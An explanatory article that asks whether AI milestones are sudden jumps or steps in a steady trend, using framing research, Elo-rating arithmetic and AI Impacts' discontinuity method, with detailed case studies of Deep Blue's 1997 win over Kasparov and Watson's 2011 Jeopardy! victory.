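# AI milestones as sudden events or gradual progress

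## What counts as a milestone, a trend and a turning point

The public learns about progress in artificial intelligence mostly through milestones, such as a program beating a champion, a company releasing a new chatbot or a system solving a famous problem. Researchers follow the same progress through ratings and test scores collected over years, which can give quite a different impression of its speed. News reports often present a milestone as a break with the past, while the people who built the system often describe it as one more step in a trend they have followed for years. Some developers do announce revolutions, however, and some reporters are sceptical of them.

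Computer chess had both kinds of record early. Kenneth Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, notes that the field judged its success by victory over the best human players rather than by standard benchmarks of hardware or software. But designers had few chances to test their machines against them, so they needed to forecast the machines' strength on the rating scale that human players use. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and the press covered the match heavily. But the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018, tracked in AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, show no jump as large as ten years of earlier progress.

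A milestone is a publicly recognised achievement by an AI system. A trend is the pattern over time in earlier systems' scores on one measure. An accurate account of an event can stress either one.

### Frames

Communication researchers call that choice of emphasis a frame. In *Framing* (1993), Robert Entman defines framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more noticeable, meaningful or memorable in a text, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, explanation of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. His example is the Cold War frame in American foreign news, in which certain civil wars were the problem, communist rebels were the cause, their aggression was wrong and the remedy was to support the other side.

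An experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, which Entman retells, shows how much this can matter. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200 people; the other had a one-in-three chance of saving everybody and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. The certain option was chosen by 72 per cent. When Kahneman and Tversky described the same two programmes in terms of deaths (400 for certain, or a one-in-three chance of none), only 22 per cent chose the certain option.

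"A computer has defeated the world champion" and "this year's program is 40 points stronger than last year's" can describe the same machine. Entman stresses that frames also work by omission. If a match report leaves out the previous year's rating, readers can't tell whether the win was a sudden jump or a small step. A builder's rating chart doesn't show why anybody outside the field cared.

Entman adds two cautions that apply to old headlines. First, a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its readers, so newspapers show how the press described an event but are only weak evidence of what the public believed. Second, journalists who follow the rules of objective reporting still often let skilful outsiders supply the frame. A company announcing its own product has an obvious interest in supplying it, so an excited news story may repeat the company's account.

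### Three senses of turning point

A turning point is a moment after which things take a different course. *Turning points* (2008), a post on the blog Understanding Society, describes a system that persists in one pattern until a singular event, then persists in a new pattern that is hard to reverse. The post gives the New Deal as a possible example, because its laws and policies constrained what later American governments could do. Its counterexample is Nguyen Van Thieu taking office in South Vietnam in 1967, which came with talk of a new era but left the old policies in place.

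In AI, it matters which pattern has changed. Measured capability can jump, so that a new system scores well above the trend of earlier systems. Researchers can adopt a different way of building systems, regardless of what happens to scores that year. Use and public response can also change, as when people take up a tool, investors and governments react, or a subject moves from specialist journals to the front page. Each kind of change needs its own evidence, because test scores can establish a jump in capability but can't show whether anyone changed how they work.

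An event can be a turning point in one of these senses without being one in another. The steamship *Great Eastern*, which set the record for ship size in 1858, weighed about five times as much as any ship before it. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* treats it as very likely a discontinuity in ship size, meaning a result well above the earlier trend. But the ship had little practical effect. Its owners never filled the holds, lost money for years and sold it, and about four decades passed before anyone built a larger ship.

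A change of method can also matter much more by one measure than by another. The strongest chess machines of the 1980s and 1990s, from Belle to Deep Blue, performed board operations in special hardware. According to Regan, 64-bit processors later eroded the advantage of special chips by letting ordinary software store each piece's position as a single number and update its possible moves in a couple of machine cycles. This changed how people built chess programs, but no famous match marks when it happened. Two people can therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether 1997 was a turning point, if one means chess ratings and the other means public interest in thinking machines.

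### Why the later course decides

The sociologist Andrew Abbott, in *On the Concept of Turning Point* (1997), argued that nobody can identify a turning point until the later course is known. In his book *Time Matters* (2001), which has a chapter of the same title, he asks why people always miss turning points as they happen. According to *Time and process* (2012), by Claire Bidart, Maria Eugenia Longo and Ariel Mendez, Abbott defines a turning point as an intense change that happens quickly but has long-lasting effects. Observers can therefore see the intensity of a change when it happens, but not yet how long its effects will last.

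Bidart and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The researcher describes the arrangement of relevant circumstances before and after the event, then compares the two. Their case is Alban, a young Frenchman whom researchers interviewed every three years for a long survey. Alban left school for a well-paid career in sales, tired of it, moved back in with his mother after his father died, and then began training as a dentist. The death set off the change of direction, but only in combination with his boredom at work, his savings, free lodging and a childhood ambition. Had he been happier in his job, the same event would have led elsewhere, and an interviewer who met him in the week of the funeral could not have known which direction he would take.

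A turning point that can be recognised only in retrospect carries a different danger, because someone who knows the ending can choose the event that best leads up to it. Michael Howlett and Klaus Goetz, in their *Introduction* (2014) to a set of articles on time in public policy, describe narrative history as reading a whole sequence backwards as a single story. They also list difficulties that Abbott himself found in the practice: it may be unclear where a story ends, several plots may overlap, and an analyst who simplifies them risks imposing an interpretation on the events. The end of the story is hard to fix for AI because new systems arrive every few months, so any date for looking back is somewhat arbitrary.

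Early claims about turning points can still be useful under Abbott's argument, but they are forecasts. Someone who calls a system a turning point in the week of its release is predicting what will follow, and later evidence can prove the prediction wrong. A jump in measured capability is easier to judge at once because it is compared with the past. Bidart and colleagues also require a turning point to be unforeseeable, which excludes many milestones. If a trend has been steady for a decade, anyone can extend it to estimate when it will reach a given level.

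### How steady progress produces a sudden event

Chess ratings allow an exact illustration. The Elo system, which the World Chess Federation uses, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts the share of points each player will take from the other:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is the player's rating minus the opponent's. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5, and a player rated 200 points above the opponent has an expected score of just under 0.76. The expected score for a series of games is the sum of the expected scores for each game.

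Suppose a program starts 100 points below the world champion and gains 40 points every year, while the champion's rating stays the same. They play six games each year.

| Year | Program's rating minus champion's | Expected score per game | Expected six-game result | Program's chance of winning the match, if there are no draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | 0.36 | 2.2–3.8 | 13% |
| 1 | −60 | 0.41 | 2.5–3.5 | 20% |
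| 2 | −20 | 0.47 | 2.8–3.2 | 29% |
| 3 | +20 | 0.53 | 3.2–2.8 | 40% |
| 4 | +60 | 0.59 | 3.5–2.5 | 51% |
| 5 | +100 | 0.64 | 3.8–2.2 | 63% |

The program's expected result rises by about a third of a point every year. It becomes the favourite between years two and three, though it improves no faster then. It has crossed a threshold, a fixed level that a steadily improving system passes at one moment. Newspapers report who won, and that changes all at once even when the program improves gradually.

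The last column is artificial, since grandmasters draw many of their games, and a 3–3 tie counts there as no win. It still shows that the date of a milestone only loosely follows a program's strength. A program 100 points weaker than the champion would win about one such match in eight, and one 100 points stronger would draw or lose more than a third of them. The date of the headline also depends on when somebody arranges a match and on luck over six games.

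People sometimes set the threshold for a milestone themselves. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, which turned a question about the rate of progress into a yes-or-no question. Regan points out that a machine had to reach Levy's rating of 2380 to meet him on equal terms.

The unit of measurement can have a similar effect. The imaginary program's rating climbs in a straight line, but its expected score against the champion takes ten years to rise from 1 per cent to 9 per cent (from 800 points behind to 400) and then gains 41 percentage points in the next ten. Scoring rules that give credit only for complete success can make steady progress look even more abrupt. Ratings are also imperfect measures. Regan mentions that players with a 200-point advantage score slightly less in practice than the formula predicts, and that national and international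 ratings have drifted apart, but considers the system reasonably reliable for projections.

Sometimes reaching a threshold on one measure produces a real jump on another. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but none could compete for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. The first non-stop flight, in 1919, averaged around four times the speed of the fastest liners, so the crossing record jumped without a similar jump in the speed of aeroplanes.

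### Measuring a jump in years

To compare jumps in such different things as ship sizes and chess ratings, AI Impacts converts each into years of earlier progress. The method extends the old trend to the date of the new result and asks how long the trend would have taken to cover the remaining distance:

discontinuity in years = (new score − score the trend predicts) / past gain per year

In AI Impacts' worked example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new development takes it to 800, which is 190 units above the 610 expected from the trend. At the earlier rate, those 190 units would have taken 95 years, so this is a 95-year discontinuity. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of at least ten years substantial and one of at least a hundred years large.

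The same jump equals more years of progress in a slow field, because its size is divided by the trend's yearly gain. A chess program 120 points above its trend is three years ahead if programs had been gaining 40 points a year, and six years ahead if they had been gaining 20. The result also depends on the shape of the trend. The worked example comes to about 81 years instead of 95 if the trend is treated as exponential growth of a third of one per cent a year. The time since the last result matters too, because the trend predicts some progress over that period. A laboratory that releases nothing for three years and then a program 120 points stronger may surprise people, but the discontinuity is zero if the trend was already 40 points a year.

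The answer also depends on what one measures. For the cotton gin, a machine that separates cotton fibre from seeds, AI Impacts lists cotton ginned per minute in perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of the product, injuries to workers, the number of gins in use and the value of cotton. A new gin could greatly change one of these and barely affect another. Anyone who can choose freely among measures can find one that jumps, so AI Impacts tries to avoid measures contrived to show a jump, such as weekly seltzer deliveries to one researcher's street from a shop her household has just found to be cheap.

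The number of earlier points also matters. AI Impacts requires at least two, since a single point has no slope, but two points fit a straight line perfectly however erratic the underlying progress is. For example, a program might have yearly ratings of 2500, 2520 and 2580, and the next year's version might reach 2700. Measured from the first rating, the trend is 40 points a year and the new version is two years ahead. Without the first rating, the trend is 60 points a year and the new version is only one year ahead. For this reason, AI Impacts reserves the word "robust" for clear departures from a well-established trend, which its researchers judge case by case.

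A single high point also doesn't show whether progress will return to its old pace from a higher level or continue at a faster one. The slope ratio (the recent rate of improvement divided by the earlier rate) measures any change in pace. AI Impacts generally waits for a second jump in a row before it assumes a faster trend.

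## Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess, 1997

IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov played two matches of six games each, fifteen months apart. In the first, in Philadelphia in February 1996, Deep Blue won the opening game, the first time a reigning world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then won three games and drew two to win the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) reports that he studied the program's play after the first game and exploited the weaknesses he found. Most observers thought that a longer match would only have increased his lead.

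Reporters could describe the 1996 match as a human victory or as an advance by the machine. An essay in Time called Kasparov's loss of a single game "species-defining" and noted that the *New York Times* had reported it on page A32. *Chess Master Beats Computer* (1996), in the Canadian magazine Maclean's, reported a human win over a tough opponent. Chabris's *The Last Human Champion?* did both, with a question mark in its title and the line "Chess Computer Gains Ground Bit by Bit" below it.

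### The rematch

IBM said the 1996 match had brought it more than $250 million worth of free advertising, and it offered Kasparov a rematch. Kasparov and Deep Blue played from 3 to 11 May 1997 on the 35th floor of a Manhattan office building, while up to 500 people watched on screens in an auditorium downstairs. The prize fund was $1.1 million, with $700,000 for the winner. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four of the six points.

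Kasparov won the first game comfortably. In the second he steered for a closed position, in which pawns block the centre and there are few captures to calculate, because computers usually played aimlessly in such positions. Deep Blue slowly restricted his pieces until he resigned. By the next day, chess players on the internet had found that he could have forced a draw by giving check indefinitely. The next three games were draws, which left the score level, although Kasparov missed at least one win in the fourth. In the last game, Kasparov chose a defence he rarely played, made a well-known opening mistake on his seventh move, probably by playing two moves in the wrong order, and resigned on move 19.

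Deep Blue won 3½–2½. If Kasparov had found the draw in game two and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3.

### "The Brain's Last Stand"

*Newsweek* had put Kasparov on its cover under the words "The Brain's Last Stand". Weber (1997) wrote in the *New York Times* article *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ* that Deep Blue had "unseated humanity, at least temporarily" as the best chess player on the planet. Keene (1997) wrote in *How Kasparov lost* that the story took up nearly the whole front page of the London *Independent*, though Keene thought Kasparov had defeated himself. Schaeffer and Plaat noticed during the match that the media treated Kasparov's win in game one as routine, then produced an "avalanche" of coverage when the machine won game two.

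The columnist Charles Krauthammer made the most ambitious case that the match was a turning point in his essay *Be Afraid* (1997), now in the Washington Examiner's archive. He based his argument on game two, and thought the blunder in game six was entertaining but unimportant. He wrote that computers win by calculating tactics, but the position in game two offered almost none. Yet grandmasters said they would have taken the machine for a great human player if they hadn't known who was playing. In 1950, Alan Turing had proposed judging a machine by whether its answers can be told apart from a person's, whatever goes on inside it. Krauthammer concluded that Deep Blue had passed Turing's test for chess, and that if enough calculation could turn into something like intuition in chess, it might do so elsewhere. He thought a more general intelligence might take decades, and self-awareness perhaps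 centuries more.

Krauthammer's comparison with Turing's test is loose, because the grandmasters knew which player was the machine and weren't asked to pick out its games from an unlabelled set. He also compared Deep Blue to the human brain, which grew more complex in small steps until thought appeared. He was therefore describing the crossing of a threshold, which doesn't require a sudden jump in the machine's ability.

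Many journalists did not share the alarm. In a survey for *Slate* that week, Saletan (1997) sorted the commentary into twenty positions and called "Computers are conquering us" the crudest and most common. Other writers replied that Deep Blue was a fancy calculator, that chess is a poor test of intelligence because its rules are so clear, or that people had won because people had built the machine. The *Los Angeles Times* asked in an editorial whether Deep Blue could understand a joke.

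IBM was both Kasparov's opponent and the sponsor of the match. Its chief executive, Louis Gerstner, described the contest as "the world's best chess player vs. Garry Kasparov". The head of the Deep Blue team, C.J. Tan, was more reassuring, saying that the victory showed what technology could do for people. IBM valued the free publicity at $500 million, while the marketing analysts Saletan cites put it at about $150 million, against costs of around $5 million. By either estimate, the company had good reason to encourage the drama. IBM's current history of the project, *Deep Blue*, still introduces chess as an ideal test of whether a computer could rival the human brain.

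Deep Blue's engineers didn't talk that way. When someone asked the programmer Joe Hoane how much of the work had gone into imitating human thought, he answered, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." Krauthammer quoted this too, but found it more alarming, because the machine had come to play like a human without anyone trying to make it.

### From ChipTest to Deep Blue

The engineers' account begins in the mid-1980s with graduate students at Carnegie Mellon University. One of them, Feng-hsiung Hsu, had designed a chip that generated chess moves, improving on the design of an earlier machine, Belle. Another, Murray Campbell, was a strong amateur player. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalls that the group built its first machine, ChipTest, with parts scrounged from around the department and a borrowed workstation.

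Its successor, Deep Thought, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988, the first computer win over a grandmaster at normal tournament speed. Kasparov beat it 2–0 the next year. By then IBM had taken an interest in the team, which it later hired. The subheading of the team's *Scientific American* article, *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990), listed novices, masters and grandmasters as players machines had already beaten, and raised the question of whether Kasparov would be next.

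All these machines used a scheme that Claude Shannon had outlined in 1949. The program works through its own possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on to a certain depth, scores each final position, and then works backwards, assuming that each side will choose its best move. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) explains how the 1997 machine divided up a search twelve plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). One processor searched the first four plies, which multiplied the number of positions by about a thousand. Thirty processors searched the next four, which multiplied it by another thousand. Then 480 chess chips searched the last four and scored the results. The whole system examined about 200 million positions a second and followed lines of forced moves to around 40 plies.

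For the 1996 match, working chips had arrived only three weeks before the first game, and the program crashed during play. The team then had more than a year to improve it. IBM said the new version was twice as fast. Hsu writes that more software work could have made it two to four times faster still, but that the team chose to spend the time on chess knowledge. Campbell remembers that the 1996 chips recognised a few thousand patterns, such as weak pawns or an exposed king, and that the 1997 chips recognised perhaps 8,000. The engineers could also use software to adjust how much each feature counted, and did so between games.

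The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined full-time in August 1996. He played against the machine day after day and sent Campbell notes on suspicious moves, including ones it had only considered. Campbell then had to find out whether the search or the scoring was at fault, or whether Benjamin was wrong and the move was good. He calls this work slow and painful, and says it took most of his time. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) later attributed the victory to several causes, including the chips, the parallel search, the scoring of positions and a database of grandmaster games, rather than to a single breakthrough.

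Campbell also says that people would plot the ratings of chess programs and predict that the line would flatten at master level, around 2200. When programs passed 2200, the same people moved the expected plateau to 2400, and later to 2500. In his view, evolutionary improvements and faster hardware were enough to keep the ratings rising. But he calls Deep Blue an outlier, several years ahead of ordinary PCs in speed.

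Computers' rise to the world champion's level looks more inevitable now than it did to the researchers working on it, not all of whom expected it. Hans Berliner had supervised Campbell's doctorate and led a rival chess project. He and his colleagues concluded from self-play experiments that deeper search without more knowledge would not produce a world-class program in the foreseeable future. Hsu's group predicted that searching 14 or 15 plies would give a program a rating of 3400. Regan, who recounts the dispute, places Deep Blue between the two forecasts.

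### The bishop move and the bug

Kasparov could not understand how, in game two, Deep Blue had found a subtle bishop move that he thought only a few top players would find, and then overlooked what seemed to him an easy draw. He suggested that a human might have intervened.

Schaeffer and Plaat show that Deep Blue's normal search explains both the bishop move and the missed draw. The program had been about to play a queen move that won material, but as it searched further, it rated that move lower because Kasparov would get good play in return. After about 15 minutes, five times its usual allowance, it chose the bishop move, which kept the gains without giving Kasparov that play. These lines fell within its search depth, but the drawing line ended slightly beyond it. By 2005, according to Campbell, ordinary computers could reproduce practically every move Deep Blue had made, given enough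 time.

A different move, at the end of game one, did come from a fault. Campbell told the story to Nate Silver for Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012). Deep Blue was losing, he said in an interview with UALR Public Radio (2014), and was working out how to prolong the game when it switched at the last second to a completely different move. Coldewey reports in *Glitch may have helped supercomputer beat chess champ in historic match* that the engineers believed they had already fixed the bug, which made the program choose at random when it was cornered. Silver's theory, as Boyd (2015) summarises it, is that Kasparov took the odd move as a sign of superior intelligence and lost confidence.

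Campbell says only that the bug "may have" misled Kasparov. Schaeffer and Plaat describe Kasparov as exuberant when he answered the audience's questions after game one. In an article for *Time* later that month, Kasparov called game two decisive and said it had left a scar in his memory. The bug may have made him more susceptible to that shock, but it can't explain the strong play that followed.

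### A rating list without Deep Blue

AI Impacts studied yearly ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another at tournament speed on standard hardware. AI Impacts found no jump equal to ten or more years of progress between 1984 and 2018, but it noted a four-year jump in 2008. That jump was partly a result of the testing, because the association moved some programs to a much faster computer at about the time a strong new version of the program Rybka appeared. Both changes raised the top rating.

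On the Swedish list, the best program did not pass the best human rating until 2006, nine years after the match. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) compares Rybka's 2902 with Kasparov's 2851, and warns that winning the match did not make Deep Blue the stronger player overall. The group's study of the Swedish ratings nevertheless dates superhuman computer chess to 1997. The 2006 date is also uncertain. Regan points out that games between computers do not connect to the human rating system, so 2902 on the Swedish list may not mean the same as 2902 for a grandmaster.

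Deep Blue almost certainly never appeared on the list. Hsu states that the 1997 version played only six games, all against Kasparov, and its 480 special chips were far from standard hardware. A chart in *Playing Strength*, a reference page on chess programming, relies mainly on the Swedish ratings, but its figure for Deep Blue is an estimate based on the games against Kasparov. The list is therefore good evidence that commercial chess programs improved steadily, but it can't rule out that Deep Blue itself was a discontinuity.

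### How large a jump?

Several people have estimated Deep Blue's strength in other ways.

| Evidence | Estimated rating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller version, Deep Blue Jr., against the team's own grandmasters | Above 2700 | Hsu |
| Result of the 1997 match | About 2875 | Hsu |
| Quality of its moves in 1996 | 2915 ± 200 | Regan |
| Quality of its moves in 1997 | 2850 ± 190 | Regan |

Hsu did not take Deep Blue's performance rating of 2875 too seriously, because it rests on six games. Deep Blue scored 58 per cent against Kasparov, who was rated about 2815, and the Elo formula converts that score to a rating some 60 points above his. But six games, three of them drawn, are compatible with a true strength anywhere from about 145 points below Kasparov's to about 320 above it (two standard errors either way).

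The same uncertainty affects any comparison between the two matches. Deep Blue scored two points out of six in 1996, which corresponds to a strength 120 rating points below Kasparov's. If his strength stayed the same, the two results imply that the machine gained about 180 rating points in fifteen months. Regan's estimates, based on comparing each move with the choices of a later, stronger program, show no gain, but their margins of error are wide enough to include a gain of 180 points.

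Regan's method also rates Kasparov's moves in 1997 at only 2585, give or take 260, far below his official rating. Schaeffer and Plaat, however, thought at the time that Kasparov had played the better chess but failed to convert his chances. Kasparov challenged IBM to another match of ten games, which might have helped settle the question, but IBM retired the machine.

The best evidence for a jump comes from laboratory tests. Early in 1997, Hsu's team tested a single chess chip that, because of a hardware fault, searched no faster than the best commercial program on a PC. It won all ten games against two of the top commercial programs, so its advantage can't have been speed alone. In 40 games, some of them played by Deep Blue Jr., the chips scored 95 per cent, which implies a lead of 300 to 500 rating points. By AI Impacts' figures, the best programs gained an average of 43 points a year from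 1957 to 2006 and 47 a year from 2006 to 2020. At those rates, the lead equals six to twelve years of progress, a range that includes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold for a substantial jump.

Hsu warned against reading that lead as real playing strength, because the chips kept exploiting the same few weaknesses in the commercial programs. The comparison also leaves out the team's earlier machines. Regan describes a 1998 chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which ratings climb in a nearly straight line to about 2700 for the later version of Deep Thought. The chart rates Deep Blue at only 2700 to 2750, well below the continuation of that line. Deep Blue may therefore have been far ahead of commercial programs but no more than an incremental improvement on the team's earlier machines.

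Commercial programs caught up within several years. In Regan's table of matches, Deep Fritz drew 4–4 in 2002 with Vladimir Kramnik, who had taken the title from Kasparov, and Deep Junior drew 3–3 with Kasparov in 2003. Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. Without Deep Blue, a computer would probably still have beaten the world champion by 2007.

### Kasparov's second opinion

In his *Time* article of May 1997, Kasparov wrote that a moment in game two might "mark a revolution in computer science" and deserve a Nobel Prize. By 2010, most chess programs sold in shops could regularly beat grandmasters, according to the Hannah Arendt Center's *Kasparov on the Human and the Machine* (2010), which discusses a later essay of his. Yet The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017) still called the defeat "utterly unexpected" and said that it had changed the world.

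Kasparov's book *Deep Thinking* came out in the same year. He had reanalyzed the games with modern chess programs and now thought less of both his own play and Deep Blue's. He wrote that Deep Blue was intelligent only in the way a programmable alarm clock is.

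## Watson wins Jeopardy!, 2011

Fourteen years after Deep Blue's rematch with Kasparov, IBM again pitted a machine against human champions, this time on the American television quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Its question-answering system, Watson, ran on 2,880 processor cores and had no connection to the internet. Watson played Ken Jennings, who had won 74 games in a row in 2004, and Brad Rutter, who had won more money than any other contestant.

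Three players compete on *Jeopardy!* to answer clues worth different amounts of money. Once the host has finished reading a clue, the first player to press a buzzer may answer it. A right answer adds the clue's value to the player's score and a wrong one subtracts it, so good players stay silent when they are unsure. A player who finds a hidden "Daily Double" clue can bet their whole score on it, and all three players bet on a last clue called Final Jeopardy.

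IBM recorded the two-game match in January 2011 on a copy of the set at its research laboratory, with its programmers and executives in the audience. The match aired over three days in February. Watson's best-known mistake came at the end of the first game, when it answered "What is Toronto?????" to a clue in the category "U.S. Cities". Jennings wrote "I for one welcome our new computer overlords" under his correct answer to the final clue of the match. Watson finished with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, and IBM gave the $1 million first prize to charity.

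### How the press and IBM presented the win

The Associated Press story *Machines beat us at our own game* (Borenstein and Robertson, 2011) presented Watson as the latest in a line of machines to overtake people, after others had done so at arithmetic, factory work and chess. It quoted the technology consultant Richard Doherty, who called Watson "the most significant breakthrough of this century". National Geographic's *Watson Wins Jeopardy!* (2011) introduced Watson as a computer that "seemingly came from out of nowhere". In *Elementary, My Dear Watson* (2011), the television critic David Bianculli compared the match to the folk tale of John Henry, who raced a steam drill.

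Other writers took the match as a warning about jobs. Ford (2011) predicted in *Will IBM's Watson put your job in jeopardy?* that better software and cheaper hardware could make high unemployment normal. In an essay for *Slate*, Jennings described himself and Rutter as the first knowledge workers to lose their jobs to the new machines.

Watson's victory was not a great surprise. Scientific American's *Paging Dr. Watson* reports that half of the 26 staff members the magazine informally polled picked Watson, though nobody expected so wide a margin. Some commentators were unimpressed. A writer at The New Atlantis called the win "one giant leap for robot publicity" and described Watson as essentially a search engine with some basic language processing added.

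IBM presented the win as a beginning. It invited reporters and analysts to watch the last programme in New York, and Taft (2011) reported in *IBM's Watson* that the company was ready to move on to bigger projects, starting with medicine. IBM's current history of the project, *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*, says the machine "kicked off an era of natural language processing", the branch of AI that deals with everyday language.

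*Weighing Watson's Impact*, in Communications of the ACM, noted at the time that the researchers were more modest. David Ferrucci, who led the project, wrote in NASA's magazine *ASK* that *Jeopardy!* was "only a step on the road" to better language processing. Eric Nyberg of Carnegie Mellon University, who had worked on Watson since 2007, told the Associated Press that after 25 years in the field he never felt close to the finishing line. But Ferrucci had been less modest when he was recruiting sceptical scientists, offering them a part in one of the biggest achievements in the history of computer science.

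### The progress chart

Watson's win followed earlier progress. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), published in the autumn before the match, included a chart of that progress alongside the record of past human winners.

The chart's horizontal axis shows the share of clues a player answers, and the vertical axis shows precision, the share of those answers that are correct. For each clue, Watson estimated the chance that its answer was right and gave it only if this confidence passed a threshold. With a high threshold, it would answer few clues and get most of them right, and lowering the threshold added more doubtful answers. Each version of Watson therefore appears as a curve running from its few surest answers on the left to all the clues on the right.

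The shape of the curve depends on how well a system's confidence estimates separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Ferrucci and colleagues give the example of a system that has the right answer to 40 clues in every 100. If its estimates were perfect and it answered 50 clues, all 40 right answers would be among them, giving a precision of 80 per cent. With worthless estimates, its precision would be 40 per cent however many clues it answered. *Watson's Lead Developer* (Gianchandani, 2011), a report of a talk by Ferrucci, puts Watson's confidence in Toronto at only 14 per cent. Watson would not have answered an ordinary clue with confidence that low, but Final Jeopardy requires an answer.

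Each dot on the chart represents the human winner of one of nearly 2,000 past games. The team called this cluster of dots the "winners cloud". The dots for Jennings's games are darker, and most are farther right because he answered so many clues. The following figures come from Ferrucci and colleagues.

| Player | Share of clues answered | Share of answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| IBM's older system, all clues | 100% | 13% |
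| IBM's older system, surest answers only | 5% | 47% |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% |
| Typical human winner | 40–50% | 85–95% |
| Ken Jennings, average of his winning streak | 62% | 92% |

The baseline was IBM's older system, PIQUANT, and is dated December 2006 in Ferrucci's slides (2010), also titled *Building Watson*. The first curve for the new system is from December 2007. Further curves follow in May, August and December 2008, May and October 2009, and April and November 2010, at intervals of three to seven months. They climb towards the winners cloud and then into it. The chart is titled "Incremental Progress", although according to an earlier slide the team had committed itself in 2007 to "a Huge Leap".

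There is some support for calling Watson's progress either sudden or gradual. Ferrucci and colleagues call it "incremental but steady" after some early jumps, and add that it had slowed by 2010 because the remaining problems were hard or rare. The table shows how much Watson still improved after 2008. When it answered 70 of every 100 clues, it got about 21 of those wrong at the end of 2008 and about 10 or 11 wrong in 2010.

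Watson's advance over older systems looks more sudden on *Jeopardy!* clues than on the questions those systems were designed to answer. PIQUANT and OpenEphyra, a free system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon, each answered fewer than 15 per cent of the clues correctly, while Watson's software passed 50 per cent by September 2008. But IBM had spent only four weeks adapting PIQUANT to the quiz, and little effort on OpenEphyra. Questions from TREC, a research evaluation for which both older systems had been designed, are a fairer test. On these, the older systems scored below 50 per cent, while an adapted version of Watson's software scored just over 60 per cent in 2008 and 67 per cent in 2010.

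The extra effort may explain much of that gain. Four people worked on PIQUANT for six years, while a core team of about 20 worked on Watson for three. That is two and a half times as much labour in half the time. Without yearly *Jeopardy!* scores for earlier systems, there is no trend from which to calculate the size of a discontinuity in years. The fastest known gains came in 2007 and 2008, more than two years before the broadcast.

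### How the team raised the curve

The team first spent many months trying to improve PIQUANT by adding methods from published research, with little effect. In the last quarter of 2007 it adopted a new design called DeepQA, which combined the outputs of many separate programs. Ferrucci wrote in *ASK* that developing competing algorithms gave the team a big jump in capability, and that later improvements became smaller and smaller. The move to DeepQA was arguably the project's turning point in method, and it happened in a laboratory years before the match.

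DeepQA first analysed a clue to identify the kind of answer required. It then searched its stored texts and databases for several hundred possible answers, discarded the least promising and looked for further evidence about the hundred or so that remained. More than 50 scoring programs rated this evidence, for example by comparing words, dates, places or grammar. Finally, a statistical model trained on old clues with known answers combined the scores, chose the best answer and estimated its chance of being right.

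Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate the scoring with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". A search finds the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Programs that compare words give Ford and Nixon almost the same score, because both names appear near words that match the clue. Another program compares who did what to whom, and rates Nixon higher because he received the pardon. No single program dominated the results.

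Researchers could develop their programs independently, without having to agree on a theory of language. But every two weeks the team ran the whole system on test clues, and a new program could enter the next run only if it had improved the results of the last one. This rule mattered because a program that worked well alone might add nothing to a system that already had similar ones. The team recorded more than 8,000 experiments in four years.

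Many of the improvements fixed particular errors. Welty's *Engineering Challenges in Building Watson* shows a version of the system answering "Kosher" to the clue "Grasshoppers eat primarily this". It had relied too much on words that appeared near each other, so the team added a program that compared the grammar of sentences. Another version named a film, *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*, as the father of bacteriology because one score was far above its normal range. The team capped such scores at the highest value seen in training.

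These details count against the view that Watson was essentially a search engine. Ferrucci and colleagues had tested a system that used text search alone, and its curve was almost flat, which means it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Looking answers up directly in databases worked for fewer than 2 per cent of clues. However, Information Today observed that none of the concepts in Watson was new. *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011) traced several of its strategies to the work of Boris Katz at MIT, who began building a question-answering system in the early 1980s. Ferrucci told Communications of the ACM that the breakthrough was integrating all these techniques.

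### What the chart leaves out

The chart shows how well Watson answered clues, but Jeopardy! contestants also have to be quick. Early versions of Watson took two hours to answer one clue on a single processor, which was far too slow to compete. Spreading the work over thousands of processor cores cut this to about three seconds.

Watson was also very good at the buzzer. *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2014) estimated that when Watson and two of the best human players all tried to answer, Watson would buzz in first about 70 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if all three were equally quick. Jennings wrote that the fastest thumb usually wins games between humans, and that he could not match Watson's electromagnetic one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog (2011) that nobody needed another demonstration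 that computers react faster than people.

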